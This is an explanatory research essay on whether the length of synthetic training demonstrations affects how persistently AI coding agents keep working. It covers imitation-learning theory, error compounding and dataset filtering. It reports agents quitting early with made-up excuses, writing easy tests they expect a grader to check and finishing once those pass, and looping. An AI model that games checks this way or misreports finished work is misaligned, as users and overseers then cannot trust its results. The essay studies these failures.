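# Does the length of synthetic demonstrations shape how persistent AI agents are?

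## The hypothesis: agents stop early because their demonstrations are short

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task through software tools. It runs a command, reads the result and picks its next command, until it declares the task finished or hits a limit. Developers often teach models to work this way by fine-tuning them on demonstrations from people or other models.

Agents repeatedly quit before the work is done, hand over a first attempt without checking it, or guess what the user meant instead of asking. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes agents making up nonsensical excuses for stopping early, mostly in work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. One possible cause is that agents trained on short demonstrations learn to be brief. Researchers can test this because models can generate demonstrations of almost any length.

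### Turns, trajectories and fine-tuning

An agent works in turns. In each turn, the model writes some reasoning and an action, such as opening a file or running a test, and the environment returns a result. *Understanding Software Engineering Agents* (Bouzenia and Pradel, 2025) defines a trajectory as the sequence of thoughts, actions and results, and its length as the number of turns (called "iterations" in the paper and "steps" or "episodes" in other studies). The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and instructions and usually sets a step cap, the number of turns after which it ends the run. Two of the agents in the study had caps of 40 and 100 turns, and the 120 sampled trajectories averaged about 24 turns.

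In an invented example, a bug report says that a calendar program leaves out 31 January. In turn 1 the agent lists the files and opens the one that draws the month. In turn 2 it finds a loop that ends a day too soon. In turn 3 it writes a test for January, which fails, confirming the bug. In turn 4 it makes the loop always count to 31, and in turn 5 the January test passes. In turn 6 it runs all the program's tests, and the one for February fails because the calendar now shows a 31 February. In turn 7 it replaces the fixed 31 with the true length of the month. In turn 8 every test passes, and in turn 9 the agent calls "finish" with a short summary.

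In supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on such material, a student model learns to reproduce many runs produced by a teacher model. The nine-turn run becomes nine exercises. In each, the student sees everything before one of the teacher's actions, including the bug report and the earlier actions and their results, and the correct answer is the teacher's next action. The student assigns a probability to that action, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the student to raise that probability. The student does not have to predict what the environment returns.

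This procedure cannot distinguish the teacher's good actions from its bad ones. Every response that stays in the data becomes a target for imitation, as *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) stresses, so the student learns the teacher's detours and loops along with its successes. In the calendar run, the targets include the hasty edit in turn 4, its repair in turn 7 and the call to finish in turn 9. The student therefore learns when to stop the same way it learns every other action, by copying what the teacher did in the demonstrations.

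### The hypothesis and its sources

The hypothesis is that people paid to write demonstrations mostly write short ones, that models copy the shortness along with the content, and that agents therefore stop too early, answer in one go and rarely ask questions.

Short demonstrations could make agents stop early in two ways. First, they end after few turns, so the student learns to finish early. Second, they leave little room for anything to go wrong. If the calendar run had ended at turn 5, with the January test passing, it would not have included the failed February test or the repair, and a student could not have learned from them.

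No one seems to have published the whole argument, though parts of it appear separately. The nearest general statement is a forum post, *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, based on experience at METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete. The post argues that models are weak on long tasks because they are "probably trained on more short tasks and fewer long tasks", since short tasks are easier to make and more of them fit within a fixed computing budget. This claim covers tasks of every kind, whoever demonstrated them, and concerns failure more than early stopping. The post then lists five mechanisms that could make long tasks hard for an already trained model, including accumulated small errors and poor time management.

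Among sources on human data, *Sweatshop data is over* (Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil, 2025) comes closest to the hypothesis. It describes an era in which contractors earning a few dollars an hour did monotonous, narrowly scoped labelling, and argues that models which have mastered the basics now struggle with long projects. It does not mention early stopping or unasked questions. Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil also have a stake in the conclusion, because their company builds training environments meant to replace such data. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card* (2025) lists contractors and labelling services among the model's sources of training data, and says that crowd workers help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. None of those jobs obviously requires a person to carry a task through forty steps. Neither source gives figures for the length of human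 demonstrations, so the first premise of the hypothesis remains plausible but largely undocumented.

The link from short training examples to early stopping has better support. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained student models on the same teacher trajectories cut off at different points, and they report that training on the shorter versions causes the students to stop too early. They attribute this to the second route above, in which the early part of a trajectory leaves out the recovery, correction and verification that come later. All of their demonstrations came from a model.

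On the claim about questions, the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) says that most general-purpose models learn mainly from single questions and answers, so they lack exposure to dialogues that show when to ask and tend to answer underspecified queries at once. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) speculate that the cause is instead how people rank candidate replies. Annotators usually rank them without seeing what would follow, which makes a complete but presumptuous answer look better than a question. When the researchers ranked replies by the outcome of a simulated further turn, the trained models' answers improved by about 4 to 5% on F1, a standard accuracy score. This explanation concerns how far ahead annotators look, so long demonstrations that contain no questions would not obviously help.

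Training on short examples has also been linked to short outputs in plain text generation. *Crosslingual Generalization through Multitask Finetuning*, a 2022 paper on multilingual models, reports that a fine-tuned model produced very short outputs on a task that called for several sentences. Putting fewer short tasks into the training mix fixed this, and so did preventing the model from stopping before a minimum length. The second fix needed no retraining, so the model could evidently write at length and was only stopping too soon. *LongWriter* (2024) varied the maximum output length in the SFT data and found that the maximum length of the model's own outputs changed with it. However, a model can write a longer text without having to notice an error, such as a failing test, and recover from it, which is most of what persistence means for an agent.

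People who have studied early stopping in agents directly tend to suspect other causes. Fu's *Early stopping and low-quality delivery in frontier coding agents* describes agents that guess which tests the grader will run, write a couple of easy tests and finish as soon as those pass, much as if the calendar agent had quit at turn 5. Fu reports that better SFT data helps a lot, as does a crude loop that forces the agent to continue, but considers the underlying cause unclear. Anthropic uses the word "laziness" for stopping prematurely, giving incomplete answers or cutting corners. It reduced the problem in Claude Haiku 4.5 partly by training the model to track how much of its context window, the text it can hold at once, it had used.

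### Why synthetic trajectories offer a test, and an indirect one

The obvious experiment would train a separate model on each of several sets of human demonstrations that differ in length, but human demonstrations are slow to collect. In *Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026), six annotators needed three months to write and record 369 web tasks. An automatic pipeline then produced 3,128 verified demonstrations for about four cents each, or about $125 in total. The two sets aren't directly comparable, because each generated demonstration covers a single interaction, such as setting a filter, while the human tasks chain several together. Still, at that cost a researcher can afford to generate the same material in several lengths. Cutting existing trajectories is even simpler. Dang and colleagues kept the first 4,096, 8,192, 12,288 or 16,384 tokens of each trajectory and held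 the base model and the evaluation fixed.

The hypothesis is about demonstrations by people, but these demonstrations come from a teacher model. The teacher learned its own stopping habits in training, perhaps from the same human data that is suspected of making agents stop early. Students may also learn differently from a model than from a person. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work which found that model-written responses make better training material than human-written ones, largely because they are more predictable and so easier to learn. An effect of length in synthetic data would show that students can learn when to stop from the length of what they copy, but not whether short human demonstrations made the agents now in use stop early.

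### What to measure

Five outcomes matter here. Studies define them in slightly different ways, and the table gives the meanings used from here on.

| Outcome | Definition | In the calendar example |
|---|---|---|
| Turn count | Turns from the start of the run to the finish or the step cap | 9 |
| Revision rate | Share of errors and failed checks after which the agent changes its earlier work | The February failure leads to a new edit, so 1 of 1 |
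| Ask rate | Share of underspecified tasks on which the agent asks the user a question before acting | The report says only "the calendar is wrong", and the agent asks which month |
| Premature stopping | Finishing while required work remains | Calling finish at turn 5 |
| Over-persistence | Continuing after the task is done or after progress has stopped | Ten more turns of rereading files after turn 8 |

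Persistence means continuing after an error or a partial result when more work would help. No single number measures it, and turn count is an especially poor proxy.

*Termination Lag* (2026) illustrates why with two coding agents that arrive at the same correct fix. One submits it immediately. The other spends 40 more steps rerunning tests, inspecting related code and reviewing its own changes, so it looks far more persistent by turn count but earns the same credit. The paper measures how many steps an agent takes after its code first passes the benchmark's tests. It finds this lag in recent models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, so early stopping is not universal among current agents. Some of the lag is sensible, since the agent cannot see whether its code passes the benchmark's tests. In the calendar run, for example, the code is correct from turn 7, but the agent would be rash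 to skip turn 8.

A second case comes from training data. Developers commonly apply a success filter, which keeps only the trajectories whose final result passes the task's tests. *From Patches to Trajectories* found that in one filtered collection, 7.6% of the kept runs from one teacher and 9.3% from another had used all 100 permitted turns without finishing normally, and had passed the tests by accident. These are the longest demonstrations in the set, and they show agents wandering. Length can be a symptom of trouble in ordinary runs too. For two of the three agents in Bouzenia and Pradel's sample, failed runs were longer than successful ones.

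Premature stopping is easier to recognise. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines it as ending a run when the last output does not meet the task's end requirements. In an extreme case from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a model given a multi-stage research task stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had produced a hypothesis but no experiment, and it wrote "Ready for your next instruction." That sounds like a habit from chat, where the user speaks next. It fits the hypothesis, but we can't tell the cause from a single run.

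In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on long patient-advocacy cases, 744 of 1,053 incomplete runs (71%) ended because the agent called finish before completing the required work, while 219 reached the limit of 150 actions. The main reason, according to the same analysis, was that the agents did not find a way to complete the case. Such an agent may stop because it does not know what else to do, and a preference for longer runs would not help it much.

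*When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) has the most careful design. It starts each task once from a state in which finishing is justified and once from a state in which something recoverable is still missing, so it can count both premature stops and needless continuation. From the incomplete states, a comparison controller stopped prematurely in 40 of 66 runs, while a controller using the paper's own stopping rule did so in none. Stopping rules can make such a large difference that, in any study of training data, a change of harness between experiments could outweigh the effect of the demonstrations.

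### What would count for and against

A fair test would vary only the length of the demonstrations and keep the base model, teacher, tasks, harness and step cap the same. The hypothesis gains support if student models trained on the longer demonstrations stop prematurely less often, revise more often after a failed check, and solve more of the tasks that take many steps. A higher turn count alone would be weak support, and it would not count as support if most of the extra turns came after the task was done.

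The hypothesis would be less plausible if agents stopped early just as often after training on longer demonstrations. It would also be less plausible if short demonstrations that include one failure and its repair produced as much persistence as long ones, because that would mean the content matters and length was only a proxy for it. How often agents ask the user questions provides a sharper test. If length is the cause, agents should ask more after training on longer demonstrations, even when those demonstrations contain no questions to the user. If they ask more only when the demonstrations include questions, that part of the hypothesis is wrong.

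## What imitation learning predicts about when an agent stops

An agent trained by imitation learns when to stop from its demonstrations, so longer demonstrations could change when it stops. The effect depends on whether the agent learns to stop based on how often demonstrations end or on what happens just before they end.

### Finishing as one action among others

Write hₜ for the history before turn t (the task plus all earlier actions and results), aₜ for the teacher's action in that turn, and p(aₜ | hₜ) for the probability the student gives to that action. For N demonstrations, of which the i-th has Tᵢ turns, Dang and colleagues write the loss as

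L = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₜ log p(aₜ | hₜ)

where the inner sum runs from turn 1 to turn Tᵢ. The logarithm is zero when the student gives the teacher's action a probability of 1, and becomes more and more negative as that probability shrinks, so the loss falls as the teacher's actions become more probable. The log-probability of an action is the sum over its tokens.

The length of a run enters the formula only through the last action. In a demonstration that ends normally, the correct action is "finish" on the last turn and something else on the other Tᵢ − 1 turns. If q is the probability the student gives to "finish" on a given turn, the stopping part of the loss is −log q on the last turn and −log(1 − q) on each earlier one. Learning when to stop is therefore a yes-or-no prediction problem in which "no" is nearly always right.

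### Learning a rate or learning a rule

Suppose a student gives "finish" the same probability q on every turn, regardless of the history. The loss is lowest when q equals the number of endings divided by the number of turns, which is one over the average length of the demonstrations. That is 5% for 20-turn demonstrations and about 1.7% for 60-turn ones. The chance that a run continues past turn 30 is (1 − q)³⁰, which is about 21% when q is 5% and about 60% when q is 1.7%. The average run grows from 20 turns to 60 on both easy and hard tasks.

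This student fits the hypothesis perfectly but would be a bad agent, because it would stop regardless of the state of the work. With a 5% chance of stopping each turn, it would quit within the first five turns in 23% of its runs. With a 1.7% chance, 19% of its runs would still be going after 100 turns.

A second student reads the history and learns a rule, such as "finish when all the tests pass". On the calendar bug from the previous section, it finishes in turn 9 because the tests passed in turn 8. If the 20-turn and 60-turn demonstrations both follow this rule, the student learns the same rule from either set, so its run on the calendar bug need not change. The longer demonstrations may come from harder tasks. Run length can still change if the longer set shows a different way of working. For example, a teacher that rereads all its edits before finishing produces longer demonstrations,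 and a student that copies the rereading will also take longer. The rereading caused the change, but a researcher who recorded only turn counts would attribute it to demonstration length.

Learning the rule lowers the loss, but only modestly. Over one 20-turn demonstration, stopping decisions add about 4 nats (natural-log units) to the loss of a student that finishes with a fixed 5% probability at each turn, and almost nothing to the loss of a student that has learned the rule. Those 4 nats are a small part of the total when the demonstration runs to thousands of tokens. The teacher's reason for stopping can also be hard to infer from the text. *When May an Agent Stop?* lists common signals of completion, including the word DONE, an approved checklist and a long answer after several tool calls, and points out that none of them identifies which observation supports the final claim. A student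 could learn to reproduce the signal without the check that should come before it.

### What cutting the demonstrations does

Researchers often vary length by cutting existing trajectories short. A cut removes the later turns from the student model's training examples, but it does not add a "finish" action where the trajectory now ends.

Suppose half the demonstrations in a set last 10 turns and half last 40. Each pair of one short and one long demonstration has 50 turns and two endings, so 4% of turns are endings. Cutting every demonstration at turn 20 leaves the short one unchanged but removes the second half of the long one, including its ending. The pair then has one ending in 30 turns, or 3.3%, and that ending comes from the short demonstration.

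The student that learns only a rate now runs for 30 turns on average, up from 25, and its chance of passing turn 30 rises from 29% to 36%, even though the average demonstration has shrunk from 25 turns to 15. A cut at turn 12 instead leaves one ending per 22 turns, a rate of about 4.5%, so runs become shorter. A cut at turn 5 removes every ending, so the student never learns to finish.

When a student that learns a rule will stop depends on why the short runs ended. If short and long runs both end when all the tests pass, the short ones are enough to teach the rule. The student will keep going past turn 20 on a hard task, although it has never seen what the teacher does there. But suppose the teacher ended the 10-turn runs as soon as one new test passed, because nothing else was broken on those easy tasks, while in the 40-turn runs it went on to run the full set of tests, found a failure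 and repaired it. After the cut, the only rule left in the data is "finish when the new test passes". The student then stops too early on hard tasks, even though "finish" is rarer in its training data than before.

The early stopping that Dang and colleagues observed after their shortest cut is therefore not enough to show what the student learned. A rule learned from easy tasks would produce it, and so would a higher rate of endings if the cut fell in the right place.

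### Which cue trained models use

There is some evidence that plain SFT teaches an agent to stop because the history has become long. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to follow a simulated medical interview and decide, after each answer, whether to continue or to stop and let another model make the diagnosis. After SFT on ordinary examples of stopping and continuing, the model's chance of stopping rose as the interview went on in three example interviews, apparently regardless of what the patient had revealed. On dermatology cases, which were outside its training data, the model did worse than a policy of stopping after a fixed number of questions.

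To address this, the researchers trained the student on pairs of interviews that differ only in the last question and answer. In one version, the last answer raises the rate of correct diagnosis by at least 50%, and the label is "stop". In the other, the rate stays below 30%, and the label is "continue". Both versions are equally long, so the student can't use length to tell them apart. After this training, the student's chance of stopping rose sharply when the decisive information arrived.

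The experiment plots only three interviews and involves a single yes-or-no decision, so it is much simpler than a coding agent's work. Still, it shows that SFT can teach a model to rely on the wrong cue, and that better-chosen examples can correct this without being longer.

Earlier work suggests why a model would keep track of length. In *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020) trained small neural networks on strings of nested brackets, with or without a marker at the end of each string, and tested them on strings ten times longer. Networks trained with the marker scored between 0.60 and 0.68 on choosing the right closing bracket, compared with 0.86 to 0.98 for networks trained without it. The score excludes the decision to end, so training with the marker made the networks worse at predicting the brackets themselves. Newman and colleagues hypothesise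 that a network has to track its position in the string to predict the marker, and that this tracking fails on strings longer than those it was trained on.

Leaving out the marker helped less consistently in translation, and today's agents use far larger models with a different design. If something similar holds for agents, a student model whose demonstrations all end by turn 20 might do worse work after turn 20, besides being more likely to stop.

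### How errors compound

The arithmetic so far assumes that the student's history at turn 15 resembles those in its demonstrations. Often it doesn't, because much of that history consists of the student's own actions. In the calendar task, a student might edit the wrong file in turn 2. The teacher never made that mistake, so no demonstration shows how to continue from it. The student's next action is then more likely to be wrong too, which takes it further from the demonstrations. Researchers call this covariate shift, or compounding error.

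*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the classic bound. If the student's error rate is ε in the situations the teacher encounters, and the loss on each turn is at most 1, then the student's expected total loss over T turns can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. Some tasks reach this bound. It grows with the square of T because a longer run has more turns on which a first mistake can happen and more turns afterward for that mistake to affect. With an error rate of 0.1%, the worst-case excess loss is 0.4 over 20 turns and 3.6 over 60, so tripling the length of a run makes it nine times as large.

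Later theory is more optimistic under certain conditions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analysed students that are trained with logarithmic loss, as language models are, and that apply the same parameters on every turn. If the teacher always acts the same way in the same situation and the student can represent the teacher exactly, the upper bound on the gap grows only in proportion to T when every turn earns a reward. When the total reward has a fixed range, as in a coding task that the agent either passes or fails, the gap need not grow with T at all. Consistent with this, in experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, students trained on a given number of demonstrations did no worse over longer horizons.

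The condition that the student can represent its teacher is hard for agents to meet, because developers typically use a large teacher to train a much smaller student. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies students that cannot represent their teacher. Their error can grow in proportion to the length of the sequence, and the paper suggests that any efficient change to the training method is unlikely to do substantially better in the worst case.

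Coding agents do drift in practice. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 50 runs on ten problems from a teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from each of two students trained to imitate it. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers and measured how far apart the students' and the teacher's histories were. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising steadily. Demonstrations of 20 turns would end midway through the sharp rise.

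The theory does not predict how drift affects stopping, because the training loss does not constrain the use of "finish" in situations the teacher never met. The student might give up, declare success or get stuck in a loop. In the same study, one 32-billion-parameter student sometimes submitted no patch (proposed code change), and a judging model attributed 58% of those cases to loops.

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite problem in a smaller student model. Before training, the model submitted a patch on 52% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark built from real software bugs. After SFT on a teacher's successful runs, it submitted a patch on 98% of the tasks but solved only 23%, so about three-quarters of the tasks ended with a patch that failed the tests.

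Ross and colleagues propose a remedy called DAgger (for "dataset aggregation"). It lets the student act, asks the teacher what it would have done in each situation the student reached, adds those answers to the training data and repeats. The guaranteed bound then grows with T instead of T² on tasks where the teacher could recover from a slip within a few turns.

Recent versions for language models have the teacher take over partway through a run. Lauffer and colleagues switched from student to teacher at a random point in the first 30 turns. In one run, the student failed to find the bug in 29 turns, and the teacher then found and fixed it. Training on a mixture of 961 runs with a switch and 961 ordinary demonstrations produced a student that solved 39% of SWE-bench Verified, against 36% for 3,000 ordinary demonstrations. They trained only on the teacher's part of each run. When they included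 the student's part in the loss for their best mixture, the score dropped from 40% to about 32%, barely above where the student had started.

Li and colleagues mixed student and teacher turns within a run and recorded the teacher's preferred action at every turn, so the student learned from situations its own actions had helped produce. The student solved 27% of the tasks, compared with 23% after SFT, and submitted on 98%, almost the same share as after SFT.

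This means that extra turns in a demonstration are useful if they show how to get out of the kind of trouble the student gets into. A strong teacher's 60-turn run may contain few of a weak student's mistakes, but even a very short demonstration can cover them. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States*, let the teacher take over from wherever the student had got to and continue for at most five turns.

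### The bias–complexity bound

Dang and colleagues offer a theory aimed directly at cut demonstrations. It concerns the supervision horizon H, the number of turns kept from the start of each trajectory, and asks how well a student trained on those H turns imitates the teacher over all T. The answer is an upper limit that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

excess loss ≤ B(H) + √2 · Γ · M · √[(C(H) + log(2/δ)) / N]

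The left side is the student's average imitation loss over the full trajectory, minus the lowest loss any student of its type could achieve. The terms on the right are as follows.

- **B(H)** is the temporal supervision bias, the price of never seeing the later turns. Take all the students that fit the first H turns as well as possible, and pick the one that does worst over the full trajectory. B(H) is that student's excess loss. If the calendar run stops at turn 5, a student can match every remaining turn and still do anything at all in turn 6, including finish. At H = T the bias is zero.
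- **C(H)** measures complexity. It is the logarithm of the number of students whose behaviour differs somewhere in the first H turns. Keeping more turns can only reveal more differences, so C(H) never falls as H grows.
- **N** is the number of demonstrations. Four times as many would halve the second term.
- **M** is the largest loss that a single action can cause. The logarithmic loss has no maximum, so the theory needs a floor under the student's probabilities.
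- **Γ** limits how far a small excess loss on the early turns can grow over the whole trajectory.
- **δ** is the accepted chance that the limit fails, for example 5%.

Longer supervision lowers the first term and raises the second, so the limit may be tightest at an intermediate length. Suppose, using invented values, that four successively later cuts give first terms (biases) of 0.50, 0.20, 0.05 and 0, and second terms of 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30. The sums are 0.60, 0.35, 0.25 and 0.30, so the third cut gives the tightest limit. More demonstrations shrink the second term, which under some further assumptions moves the best cut later or leaves it unchanged.

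The proof assumes that the demonstrations are independent, that the loss is bounded, that there are finitely many possible students and that Γ has a fixed upper limit. The assumption about Γ is the strongest, because Γ stays moderate only if a student's early and late behaviour are linked, for instance because the same parameters produce both. The bound describes a trade-off only if B(H) never rises with H, which Dang and colleagues assume without proof. The theory also cuts every trajectory at the same turn, while their experiments cut by token count, so the cut falls on a different turn in each trajectory.

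Neither term can be measured directly, so the researchers used rough stand-ins. They took the longest-trained student as the standard for how well a student fits full trajectories, and the student trained on 12,288 tokens came closer to it than the one trained on 8,192. Later parts of the trajectories were also harder for the students to predict. Both observations are consistent with the trade-off, although the longest-trained student may be an imperfect standard.

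A more serious limitation is that the bound covers only imitation loss on histories the teacher visited. It does not cover task success or the drift that begins once the student acts for itself. Because "finish" is a single action in a long trajectory, a student can also have a low average loss and still finish at the wrong moment. Dang and colleagues state that the bound does not predict trajectory length or persistence, and they treat the over-persistence they observed at the longest horizon as an empirical finding.

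### Predictions for turn counts and revision

Revision is only an indirect test of these accounts, because it can improve without any new skill. If a student needs three more turns to repair a failed check and stops at random on 5% of turns, it completes those three turns 86% of the time. If it stops on 1.7% of turns, it completes them 95% of the time. The table includes this effect, and its first two columns separate longer complete demonstrations from cut ones because the predictions for them differ.

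| Account | Turn count after longer, complete demonstrations | Turn count after cutting demonstrations | Revision after a failed check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The student learns how often runs end | Rises on all tasks, in proportion to length | Rises or falls, depending on the share of endings left | Rises a little with longer demonstrations, because fewer runs end before the repair |
| The student stops when the history is long | Rises, because endings come later | Stays near the length of the short runs that kept their endings | May get worse beyond the lengths seen in training |
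| The student learns a stopping rule | No change on a given task unless the rule or way of working changes | Falls if the short runs show a laxer rule | Improves only if the extra turns show repairs or stricter checks |
| Errors compound | Could go either way: drift can end in a loop or a wrong finish | Could go either way | Improves if demonstrations show recovery from mistakes like the student's own |
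| Bias–complexity bound | No prediction | No prediction | No direct prediction; longer supervision exposes later repairs but makes them harder to learn from limited data |

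## How synthetic trajectories are made and how long they are

Most synthetic demonstrations of software work last a few dozen turns. That length results from a series of decisions by dataset builders, many of them made for other reasons. They collect tasks that come with automatic tests, run a teacher model on each task several times, usually keep only the runs that pass, drop or truncate runs that do not fit the student model's context window, and fine-tune the student on the rest. Each stage before fine-tuning can remove long runs, and some also remove very short ones.

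AI developers rely on runs made by models partly because records of people at work are scarce. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* that the training tasks of SWE-bench, the parent of SWE-bench Verified, contain programmers' finished patches but not the steps that led to them. They credit AgentTuning (2023) and similar work from that period with showing that weaker models improve by learning from stronger models' trajectories.

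### Collecting tasks that a test can check

A software task for training usually consists of an earlier version of a project's code, a description of a bug or missing feature, and tests that fail until someone fixes the bug or adds the feature. Pan and colleagues' SWE-Gym collection has 2,438 such tasks from 11 Python projects. Getting the projects to run took about 200 hours of human work. The original developers' fixes changed about 70 lines in two or three files on average.

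Because real tasks take so much work to prepare, other teams create synthetic ones. SWE-smith does this by adding bugs to existing code. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports that SWE-smith produced 50,000 tasks from 128 projects.

Some dataset builders limit task size before any agent runs. For *SWE-Next*, Liang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) searched the histories of 3,971 projects for usable bug fixes. They first excluded large changes, with typical limits of five files and 200 lines outside the tests. They then ran the tests before and after each of 102,582 changes and kept the 2,308 that made a failing test pass without breaking another. A dataset built this way contains no large tasks, however persistent the teacher is.

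*On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (Pi, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes the Nemotron terminal corpus, a set of about 490,000 trajectories for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Just over half come from tasks that a model invented, many of which combine three to five skills. The rest come from existing problems in mathematics, programming and bug fixing. In a third of the corpus, the agent solves a mathematics problem and saves the answer in a file, so it probably has little reason to work for long.

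Nanbeige LLM Lab's *Nanbeige 4.2-3B* (2026) describes a pipeline for tool use that can lengthen trajectories. The lab collected descriptions of thousands of real tools and rebuilt many of the tools as working Python functions. One model writes tasks, along with programs that check the results, and another attempts each task several times. When the second model solves a task reliably, the first makes it harder, for instance by requiring a longer chain of tool calls. Web demonstrations can be much shorter, and those of Pham-Dinh and colleagues each contain a single interaction.

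### Running the teacher

The largest success-filtered dataset considered here is Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026). Together AI ran the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B four or eight times on each of about 51,000 tasks, capping each run at 100 steps, and obtained 258,134 trajectories. For *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran their teacher models 3 to 12 times per task.

Giving the teacher several attempts at each task adds harder tasks to the dataset. On one of Together AI's three task collections, the teacher solved 63% of tasks with one attempt and 80% with eight. The remaining 20%, presumably the hardest, are missing from a dataset that includes only successful runs.

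The teacher's instructions also affect trajectory length. Together AI's prompt sets out eight phases of work, including a script to reproduce the bug, tests of unusual cases and a final review, with an instruction to keep revising until all tests pass. The student receives the same prompt during evaluation, so some of its persistence may come from following instructions rather than from imitating long runs.

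In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) ran the same teacher in the same harness with and without letting it run the project's code. When it could run the code, most trajectories took 20 to 60 turns. When it could not, and the prompt left out the testing phases, they typically took 10 to 30 turns and contained 40% fewer tokens. The two sets of tasks differ, so this is not a controlled comparison, but testing probably accounts for much of the gap.

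Turn counts from different harnesses are not fully comparable either. The harness behind the terminal corpus lets an agent send several commands in one turn, while Ludwig and colleagues keep only runs with exactly one tool call per turn, so ten turns in the terminal corpus may contain more work than ten in theirs.

### What a success filter does to length

In Together AI's data, failed runs took 18 to 28% more steps than solved ones, depending on the task collection. Solved runs averaged 48 to 56 steps and failed runs 61 to 72. Weighted by the number of runs, the average was about 57 steps for all trajectories and about 52 for the 155,144 that passed. Keeping only the runs that passed therefore shortened the average demonstration by about 9%. Together AI regards this as a benefit because it wants the student model to learn efficient work, not long, unproductive sequences.

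Song and colleagues found a similar pattern across four task collections. Solved runs cluster between 20 and 60 turns, and the success rate falls as the number of turns rises. This does not show that length causes failure, because hard tasks take more turns and the teacher also fails them more often. Song and colleagues name both difficulty and the noise that builds up in a long history as causes. To the extent that difficulty is the cause, filtering for success shortens the data by removing hard tasks, and with them the examples of what a teacher does when its first attempts fail.

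SWE-Gym is an exception. Its 5,557 failed runs averaged 39 messages and its 491 solved runs 40, at about two messages per turn. The averages hide a large difference in spread:

- At least a quarter of the failed runs ended within nine messages, or about four turns.
- At least a tenth of the failed runs reached 100 messages, close to the 50-turn cap that applied to some of them.
- Only about 5% of the solved runs had fewer than 19 messages.

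The success filter removed both the quickest and the longest failures. The quick ones look like premature stopping, although some may have had technical causes. If they were premature stops, the filter kept the teacher's worst examples of this habit out of the student's training data.

A low step cap makes the filter remove long runs even more disproportionately. Liang and colleagues allowed 40 steps, and 87.4% of their failed runs ended at that limit, so removing failures mostly removes runs of the maximum length.

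Liang and colleagues also sorted their successes into "clean" ones, in which the earlier tests passed as well, and "recovery" ones, in which at least one test failed before the final repair. Keeping recovery successes preserves some revision even in short demonstrations. However, the definition of recovery seems loose. An agent that writes a failing test to confirm a bug, as in turn 3 of the calendar example, would appear to qualify without having made a mistake.

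Running the teacher several times on each task also biases the data toward easy tasks, because a task that the teacher solves in all eight attempts can contribute eight demonstrations, while a task that it solves once contributes one. In one set of experiments, Pan and colleagues countered this by keeping at most two runs per task. When choosing which runs to keep, they preferred those with fewer turns, which favours short demonstrations.

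Song and colleagues instead kept only tasks of middling difficulty, dropping those that their teachers had solved in every attempt or in none. A student trained on the remaining tasks scored 57.8% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 54.2% for one trained on a random sample of successful runs. Both averaged about 94 turns per run.

Filters that discard runs for formatting or tool errors can remove examples of a teacher correcting its own mistakes, even when the run solves the task. Song and colleagues discard any run that contains a malformed action, and Ludwig and colleagues discard runs with three or more errors in using the editing tool.

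Some datasets include failed runs. Ludwig and colleagues kept them in their smaller set because it had only about 13,000 trajectories. Pi and colleagues tested the effect of filtering by training students on runs from their invented tasks and evaluating them on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 handmade terminal tasks. A student trained on all 264,207 runs solved 12.4% of the tasks, compared with 5.1% for a student trained only on the 83,448 successful runs. Pi and colleagues suggest that students learn to recover from mistakes by seeing realistic errors in failed runs. But the unfiltered set was also about three times as large, and the extra data alone might explain the gain.

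### Fitting runs into the context window

A student can learn only from the part of a trajectory that fits into its training context, so the context limit acts as a second step cap. SWE-Gym's solved runs use about 1,000 tokens per turn and CoderForge's about 800. At those rates, a limit of 32,768 tokens holds 33 to 41 turns, 80,000 holds 80 to 100, and 128,000 holds 128 to 160.

CoderForge's median trajectory has 38,052 tokens, so more than half of its demonstrations would exceed the 32,768-token limit common in other datasets. Its own 128,000-token limit hardly matters, because 99% of its trajectories have fewer than about 91,000 tokens. Its 100-step cap is the tighter constraint.

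Builders can drop a run that is too long or cut off its end. Song and colleagues drop solved runs with more than 80,000 tokens or 100 turns, about 5% of the total, and the demonstrations they keep still have their endings. Pi and colleagues let the training software cut long runs at 32,768 tokens, which removes their endings.

Only 104,603 of the terminal corpus's 264,207 runs on invented tasks were complete, so about 60% lacked an ending even before any cut. When Pi and colleagues removed the incomplete runs to keep the student from becoming too verbose, its score fell from 12.4% to 6.7%. However, removing them also made the training set much smaller, and scores alone cannot show whether the student stopped at better moments.

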